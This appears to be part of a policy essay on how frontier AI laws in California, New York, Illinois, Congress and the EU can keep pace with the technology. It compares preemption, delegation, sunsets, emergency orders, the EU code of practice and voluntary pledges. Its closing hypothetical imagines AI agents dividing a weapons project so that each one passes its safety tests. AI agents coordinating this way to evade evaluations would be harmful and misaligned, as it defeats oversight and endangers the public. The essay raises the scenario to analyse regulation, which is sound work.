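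Developers can comply with a stricter rule much more easily than with a contradictory one. A developer that reports incidents within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. None of the three laws requires a developer to publish something that another requires it to keep secret, which would be a real problem. The laws could still diverge. If California alone lowered its compute threshold to 10^25, as AB 1 proposes, some models would count as frontier models only there.

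The complaint is stronger for companies that use AI. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that California's legislature passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on the last day of its session. One of them, now law, bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. The state's main business lobby objected that the bill's definitions were too broad. A firm with 60 employees and customers in several states has to follow every such law, and it resembles the French companies much more than OpenAI does.

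President Trump tried to limit state AI laws with an executive order on December 11, 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* describes the order's main legal arguments. Federal agencies might claim that disclosure rules force companies to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, or that a patchwork of state rules burdens interstate commerce. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting standard that would displace state ones.

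The order did little to stop the frontier laws. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois passed its law the following summer. As of July 2026 the FCC had not acted, and Crowell & Moring doubted that the agency could override state laws without clear authority from Congress. The commerce argument has also been harder to win since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers in other states raise pigs for sale in California. The order may have discouraged other states from passing bills, but that would be hard to detect.

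Congress could preempt state AI laws but has been reluctant to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. But according to Hashim, the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July 2026 would have displaced the three states' frontier laws, and the draft Great American AI Act would displace state laws on model development for three years. Hashim and colleagues compared the revised FRONTIER Act with the other two main bills of December 2026 and found that none of the three would override stronger state laws.

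### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's leaked draft of October 2026 would replace the laws of California, New York and Illinois with a federal one, but leave alone state laws on matters such as child safety. Preempting a state law is easiest to defend when the federal replacement is at least as strong, and critics say this one would be weaker.

First, the bill would have outside evaluators assess each developer, but it sets no standards for the evaluators and lets them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

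The Commerce Department would also have difficulty blocking a model. It would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of allowing the release.

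The last problem is that the rules would be hard to change. The draft would never let the Commerce Department set its own safety standards, so only Congress could strengthen the rules, and its record on AI so far gives little reason to expect it to act quickly.

Hashim says the draft improved on the original FRONTIER Act's provisions on company security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research. Requiring a court order also protects companies from officials who might use a safety law to punish a firm they dislike. Mowshowitz thinks fear of such officials explains the draft. That fear is understandable in a company that received an export-control letter from the Commerce Department in June, but requiring officials to give reasons and then allowing a fast appeal could address it with less risk to the public. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that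 the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

### States as laboratories

The usual defense of state laws comes from Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state can serve as a laboratory and try experiments without risk to the rest of the country. Boilers on land are a good example. After an explosion killed 58 people at a Massachusetts shoe factory in 1905, Massachusetts wrote detailed boiler rules, and Ohio followed. For a few years manufacturers had to meet different rules in different states, which they disliked, so the American Society of Mechanical Engineers drew up a uniform code. Published in 1915, it was adopted by many states and became the national standard.

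AI laws have started to develop in the same way. Illinois copied California's law and added audits, and California has since joined Connecticut and Virginia in creating a system for independent AI verification.

But states are less useful as laboratories when developers sell the same models everywhere. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, according to Dougherty. A law in Illinois therefore affects the whole country, and no state is left as a comparison group to show whether the law made models safer. States can still learn which procedures work. For example, once all three laws are in force, officials could compare the reports a company files under a 15-day deadline with those it files under a 72-hour one.

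### Slowing down on purpose

The sponsors of California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, regard slower innovation as a benefit rather than a cost. Senator Josh Becker introduced the bill on December 7, 2026, saying that AI development was "just moving too fast," as White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Lawmakers also proposed a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI that day, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

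According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill's two main limits would begin on April 1, 2027. They would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and have trained a model using more than 10^25 operations.

One bill would cap the share of its computing power that a developer may use for frontier research, but it leaves the percentage blank. If the cap were 40 percent, a developer using 60 of its 100 units of computing for research would have to cut research to 40 units or expand its total to 150. A company with many paying customers could therefore meet the cap more easily than one that mostly does research, and a company could do more research under the cap by buying more chips.

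The other limit is a waiting period after a developer last changes a model's weights, during which it could sell the model to customers but could not use it to automate its own AI research. The aim is to slow the loop in which each model helps to build the next. California's Office of Emergency Services could impose other limits from July 2027. Developers would also have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing between research, safety and customers, according to Newsweek.

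Supporters argue that companies can't slow down alone. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said at the bill's launch that developers know their work could be catastrophic but won't risk falling behind. If he is right, a rule that binds all the leading American developers could give each of them a slowdown it wants but can't achieve alone. Mowshowitz endorses the bill and says that slowing progress is "the point." A year earlier, he would not have endorsed such a bill, for fear that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He changed his mind because he believes AI could begin fully automating its own development within a year. Someone who thinks that is decades away has much less reason to accept slower progress.

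The bill might not slow AI development much. Lifland and colleagues support it and have advised one of its co-sponsors. But they warn that models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations are exempt from both limits, so developers could do research with small, newly trained models, which may already outperform the older large ones. Start-ups could also use a leading developer's newest model for AI research and pass on the results. Independent checks of the monthly reports would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Lifland and colleagues think the bill might gain about a year, an estimate they call quite optimistic.

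The most common objection is that rivals abroad would not slow down. If the bill reduced American developers' pace by a third for a year, it would set them back four months. A six-month lead over Chinese developers would shrink to two months, and a three-month lead would disappear. Companies that California can't regulate might then release the same dangerous models slightly later.

Becker replies that nobody wins a race to build a system that humans can't control. This is a good answer if the main danger is loss of control, which would threaten everyone whichever country built the system, but a weaker one if the main danger is a hostile government with better cyberweapons. The loss from slowing down also depends on how rivals make progress. If they rely heavily on distilling American models and copying published research, they would slow down too, though probably by less.

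Lifland and colleagues hope to use the extra time to seek federal and international limits, which would answer the objection directly. A year's delay in California alone would be hard to justify on those grounds if no such limits followed, unless safety researchers used the time well. The objection is weak against disclosure laws, because publishing a safety framework barely reduces an American developer's lead.

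## Writing rules that can change with the technology

Legislators can help the law keep pace with AI by slowing AI down, as California's SB 27 would. They can also write a law broadly enough to cover dangers nobody has foreseen, or let officials update the details without a new statute. Governments have tried most of these methods on other technologies, and each tends to fail in a different way.

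### Rules and standards

A rule specifies in advance exactly what people must do, as a speed limit does. A standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed," leaves a judge or official to decide afterward whether someone's conduct met it. Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that rules cost more to write than standards but less to apply, so a rule is worthwhile when the same situation comes up often.

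Suppose a legislature in 2024 worried that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. It could write a rule requiring developers to give each new model a written virology exam and add filters if the model outscores the average expert. Or it could adopt a standard requiring developers to take reasonable care to keep their models from helping anyone make a pathogen.

At first the rule works better, because developers know what to do and a junior official can check that they did it. Two years later, models can work as agents that plan a project and correct a novice's mistakes over several weeks, and a written exam doesn't measure that ability. The rule therefore exempts a model that coaches novices well but does poorly on the exam, and requires filters on a harmless model that has memorized the textbooks.

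The standard covers the coaching agent without amendment. But nobody knows what reasonable care requires until a court decides, and there may be no case until someone has made a pathogen. Until then, cautious developers may do more than the standard requires, and reckless ones may do much less.

Kaplow's test doesn't settle the choice between rules and standards for frontier AI. Only a few companies release frontier models, so a detailed rule might apply just a few dozen times before it went out of date. That favors a standard, but standards become clearer as courts decide more cases, and catastrophes are too rare to produce many cases.

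Many laws combine rules and standards. New York's 72-hour deadline for developers to report a critical safety incident is a rule, but the period can start when a developer has facts supporting a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred, which is a standard. Deadlines work well as rules because their meaning doesn't change with new models. A bill with too many standards can also lose support. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, Governor Hochul complained when she signed the original RAISE Act that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity."

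### Reviews and expiry dates

A legislature can require officials to reconsider a law on a schedule. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year. New York's AI office will include recommended changes in its annual reports starting in January 2028.

When scheduled review fails, it is usually because it doesn't lead to any change. The federal Clean Air Act is stricter than California's law because it requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its air quality limits every five years and revise them if appropriate. Yet the agency left its 1978 limit for lead unchanged for 30 years, while researchers found harm to children at lower and lower exposures. It cut the limit by 90 percent in 2008, after a lawsuit forced it to finish a review. A court might order California's department to deliver its recommendations, but it couldn't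 make the Legislature adopt them.

A sunset clause puts more pressure on legislators, because the law expires on a set date unless they renew it. But a useful law can lapse for reasons unrelated to its merits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protected companies from lawsuits when they shared evidence of hacking, had supporters in both parties but expired on September 30, 2025, as the federal government shut down. Congress revived it in November, but only temporarily.

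The effect of a sunset clause depends on which provision expires. The draft Great American AI Act would preempt state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If Congress then did nothing, the states would get their powers back. A sunset therefore suits preemption better than a safety duty, because the public would lose the duty's protection if Congress didn't renew it.

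### Letting an agency fill in the details

Under delegation, the legislature passes a general statute and an agency writes the detailed rules. New York's office can adopt rules "as needed" to carry out the RAISE Act, while California gave its agency no such broad power, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. Large developers will share the New York office's operating costs, which should help it afford expert staff.

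The office belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which has a fairly good record of writing rules quickly. In September 2016 the department proposed a cybersecurity regulation for banks and insurers, and the final version took effect the following March. A major update took longer, about a year from formal proposal to adoption in November 2023.

An agency's rules can be delayed, and a court can also strike them down if it decides the agency went beyond what the legislature authorized. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a state health council's limits on indoor smoking, partly because legislators had repeatedly considered such limits without agreeing on any. The AI office could face the same argument if it required independent audits or prohibited unsafe releases, since the legislature removed both from the RAISE Act in 2026. A rule specifying how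 much detail a safety framework must contain would be easier to defend.

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the threshold of 10^25 operations, while California's Legislature kept the equivalent decision for itself. The Commission makes the change by a "delegated act," which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months.

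### Duties that start with a test result

A law can also impose a duty when a model's measured capability passes a set level. Unlike a compute threshold, this level wouldn't need to change as developers learn to reach the same capability with less compute.

American banking law has worked this way since 1991. As a bank's capital falls through set levels, regulators must impose tighter restrictions. Once capital falls to 2 percent of assets, they generally have 90 days to close the bank or place it under a conservator. Congress wanted to stop regulators from hoping, as they had in the 1980s, that failing banks would recover. The Government Accountability Office found in 2011 that the system had not prevented widespread losses in the financial crisis, partly because a bank's capital often falls only after the bank is in serious trouble.

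Capability tests can lag in the same way. A model might score below the trigger in March, and in June its users might find tools that let it do much more. The law would have to require new tests after release, and someone would have to notice that the old test no longer measured the danger. A capability trigger also doesn't cover dangers that nobody has written a test for.

### Supervised trials and emergency orders

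In a supervised trial, often called a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product on a limited scale while a regulator watches and sometimes waives a rule. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one for financial firms in 2016. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli et al., 2020) found that firms raised about 15 percent more capital after entering it, but didn't examine whether the trials made customers safer.

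In January 2026, Utah announced a trial in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews routine prescriptions. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the system works alone. If none of the 250 contained a serious error, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2 percent. A trial of that size can find common mistakes, but it would almost certainly miss a disaster that happens once in a million uses. Trials therefore work better for products built on AI models than for the catastrophic risks that frontier laws cover.

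Emergency powers let officials act before they have to defend the decision, and the proposals in Congress set different conditions for using them. The SAFE AI Act draft would allow halting orders for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger," according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. The Homeland Security shutdown bill would cover systems capable of "catastrophic harm," according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

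Officials with such a power may hesitate to use it. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, the Federal Aviation Administration told pilots how to respond to the fault but let the plane keep flying. That December, the agency estimated that the uncorrected design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It grounded the plane in March 2019, three days after a second crash brought the death toll to 346.

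The opposite failure is an emergency that never ends. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents were still renewing it more than 40 years later. An AI law could limit this risk by making each halting order expire after a month or so unless officials gave a court evidence for extending it.

### The EU's code of practice

A law can leave the details to a code or technical standard, which can be revised without reopening the statute. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks without explaining how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on July 10, 2025, explains how to do so.

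The Commission's AI Office organized the drafting and appointed 13 independent experts to lead it, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About 1,000 people from companies, universities and advocacy groups took part, starting in September 2024. The final text came ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that large developers had better access to the experts than other participants did.

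Two of the code's chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, is only for providers of models with systemic risk. Its ten commitments amount roughly to this process:

1. The developer identifies the model's systemic risks. It must always consider weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and it must also look for other risks.
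2. It tests the model and, with some exceptions, has independent outside evaluators test it too.
3. It compares the results with risk tiers it has defined in advance, usually by capability. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.
4. It decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it must reduce them before going ahead.
5. It sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time of release, then monitors the model, reports serious incidents and reassesses the risks if new evidence undermines its conclusions.

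The code can apply to dangers its drafters did not foresee, because its tiers are capability triggers and its duty to look for other risks is a standard. Its main weakness, which SB 53 shares, is that developers define their own tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable, although the AI Office can question those decisions.

Providers don't have to sign the code, but they must comply with Article 55. Signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance until official European standards replace it. A provider that doesn't sign must show that its own methods are adequate. The Commission said it would focus on whether signatories were following the code, and the AI Act lets it consider their commitments when it sets a fine. Signing therefore makes supervision more predictable, but signatories can still be fined.

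By early August 2025, 26 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. None of the leading Chinese developers was on that first list.

The Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026), they include evaluating models before release and restricting access to them. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

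The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. Mätzler concludes from the requests that the office now expects companies to have their documents ready and to have either signed the code or complied with its three chapters in another way. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints from the public and from companies that build on other companies' models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser.

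The EU unit that evaluates AI models has only 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). OpenAI had signed the code a year before the break-in.

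The code has also needed interpretation. One of its ten commitments requires a company to decide who inside it is responsible for managing systemic risk. In October 2026, 15 months after the code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explained that this commitment covers four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance that they are doing so properly. The report includes a detailed checklist for companies, based partly on practice in other dangerous industries. A code is supposed to gain detail gradually, but at one commitment every 15 months, covering all ten would take more than a decade.

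### Soft law and the record of pledges

The code is a hybrid, a voluntary document backed by a statute with fines. Gary Marchant, who favors softer tools because law trails technology, defends a wider range of them in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). He argues that soft law is easier to try out and abandon, can cross national borders, and can begin before anyone agrees on a statute. It can also become more binding over time. A court may treat an industry's accepted principles as the measure of reasonable care, and an insurer may refuse to cover a company that ignores them.

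Marchant's best example is stem cell research. Leading journals require scientists to show that they followed agreed research standards, and those who didn't may be unable to publish. This enforces the standards without government penalties. But AI developers don't depend on journals, and Marchant admits that guidelines are harder to apply when following them would reduce profits.

Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft law programs on AI from around the world. About two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring they delivered what they promised. The two features that made programs more effective were indirect enforcement, like that of the journals, and perceived legitimacy.

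Another of Marchant's examples, nanotechnology, better supports the other side. Marchant wrote in 2021 that people had been insisting on hard law for nanotechnology 15 years earlier and that the United States still had none specific to it. In 2008 the EPA asked companies to report voluntarily the nanomaterials they made. About 30 companies did, and the agency estimated that the reports left out roughly 90 percent of the materials likely to be on the market. In 2017 it made a one-time report mandatory.

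AI companies' record on voluntary pledges is mixed:

| Pledge | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2023: OpenAI promises 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling superintelligent AI | OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received that share |
| From July 2023: companies make voluntary safety and security commitments to the White House | Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies' public conduct in 2025. The average was 53 percent, and 17 percent on protecting model weights |
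| May 2024: 16 companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025 | Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were among those that did. xAI published a draft, promised a final version within three months, and took about six |

The White House scores may be too low, because a company can protect its weights without publishing how. Still, companies seem to keep a pledge more reliably when it has a deadline and outsiders can see the result, as with the Seoul pledge. OpenAI's pledge involved scarce computing power that its other teams wanted, and only insiders could see how the company divided it. The 1974 moratorium on DNA experiments shows that people sometimes keep a pledge that requires sacrifice.

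Companies made several more pledges in late 2026. The White House accord came in September. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted it, and notes that Microsoft and Amazon attended the event without signing. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed a call from French President Emmanuel Macron that includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Dumfries House Principles followed by early December. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) reports that a British nonprofit drafted the ten principles and that negotiations had begun two months earlier, after an invitation from King Charles.

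These pledges are too new to judge, but they illustrate the usual objections to soft law. A company that drafts its own obligations is likely to choose ones it finds acceptable. No voter or legislature approved the pledges, and breaking them carries no legal penalty. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than a dozen other organizations wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026).

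Marchant could answer that a weak pledge in two months is better than a strong law in ten years, which is true if the pledge doesn't delay the law. But it might, because companies adopt soft law partly to prevent formal regulation, as Marchant acknowledges, and legislators may feel less urgency once companies have made voluntary commitments.

### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed another way to update rules quickly while keeping them legally binding. Under their plan, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company must choose one of these regulators, pay it and obey its rules. The regulators compete to find better methods, and the government can revoke the license of any that fails to achieve the required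 outcomes.

Regulatory markets go further than California's SB 813 or the FRONTIER Act, in which private organizations mainly verify what developers do. In a regulatory market, private organizations also write the detailed rules. This is attractive because a private regulator can pay its engineers well and change a test in a week, while the public keeps control of the goal. Self-driving cars would be a promising place to try this, because cars drive billions of miles and the government could compare accident rates under different regulators.

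Catastrophic risk is a much harder case because the government would have few outcomes to compare. Suppose that developers supervised by a good regulator have a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe each year, and those supervised by a bad one have a 5 percent chance. After ten years, the good regulator would have a 90 percent chance of a clean record, and the bad one would still have a 60 percent chance. The government usually couldn't tell which regulator deserved to lose its license until after a catastrophe.

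Developers would also have a reason to pick the most lenient regulator, as factories in Gujarat did with their auditors. A similar problem with credit rating agencies was more costly. Before 2008, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and government rules relied on the ratings. Competition did not help, because the agencies were competing to please the banks. The official inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

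Hadfield and Clark expect the government to prevent this by supervising the private regulators closely. But to judge the regulators' methods without waiting for a disaster, the government would need much of the expertise it was relying on them to provide. With that expertise, it might do better to test the models itself. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks this could be faster because there are so few developers.

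### A new danger in January

Suppose that in mid-January 2027, researchers show that AI agents from several companies can divide a weapons project among themselves. Each model passes its safety tests because it handles only a harmless piece of the work. No existing law specifically requires developers to test for this kind of combined work. The table estimates when each method could first impose a duty to deal with this risk.

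| Method | Earliest duty | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Existing standards, such as reasonable care or the EU code's duty to reassess risks | January 2027 | Nobody knows exactly what they require |
| Federal emergency order | January or February 2027 | Congress would have to have passed the power already |
| Emergency rule in New York | February 2027 | Lasts 90 days unless renewed, and must fit the RAISE Act |
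| Voluntary pledge | March 2027 | No legal penalty |
| Ordinary rule in New York | Late 2027 | A court could strike it down |
| Revised EU code | Late 2027 | Companies can decline to sign |
| New California statute | January 2028 | The Legislature must agree in its 2027 session |
| California's scheduled review | January 2029 | The Legislature can ignore it |
| Capability trigger | Once someone has a reliable test | No test exists for combinations of agents |
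| Three-year sunset | Up to 2030 | Forces a decision only when the law expires |

A supervised trial isn't in the table because it would place duties only on companies that joined. The date for New York's ordinary rule assumes that drafting would take a few months and that the rule would then move at about the pace of the department's first cybersecurity regulation. The date for the EU code assumes that a revision would take about as long as the original. California's review would be slow partly by chance, because the first recommendations are due two weeks before the discovery and the next a year later. A bill based on the second set would normally take effect in January 2029.

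How quickly government can respond depends mostly on what officials are already allowed to do. New York's office could act within weeks if it had staff and the danger fell within the RAISE Act. If Congress started from nothing, it would need months even at an unusually fast pace. The FRONTIER Act moved that fast, and it still took seven weeks to go from a discussion draft to an introduced bill, which imposes no duties until it is enacted.

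Suppose Congress had anticipated something like this and passed the draft SAFE AI Act on the day of the discovery. The Commerce Secretary could halt the most dangerous models almost immediately. But the government's safety standards and most other measures would not begin until July 2028, later than every dated method in the table except California's review and the sunset. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. If algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, developers could reach January's capabilities by then with about a fifteenth of the computing power.

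Eighteen months is not long for an AI law. The EU gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models two years after its AI Act entered into force. The Commerce Department would have to hire and train evaluators who could work inside the companies, and its existing testing center has little money. Once the system was running, the government could revise its safety standards without going back to Congress, which partly supports Jacobs's claim that the bill is "built to adapt as the technology changes."

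But some duties need less preparation. SB 53 took effect three months after Governor Newsom signed it, because an office can receive incident reports and safety frameworks long before it can test a model. Congress could require those filings just as quickly and keep the 18 months for the evaluators.
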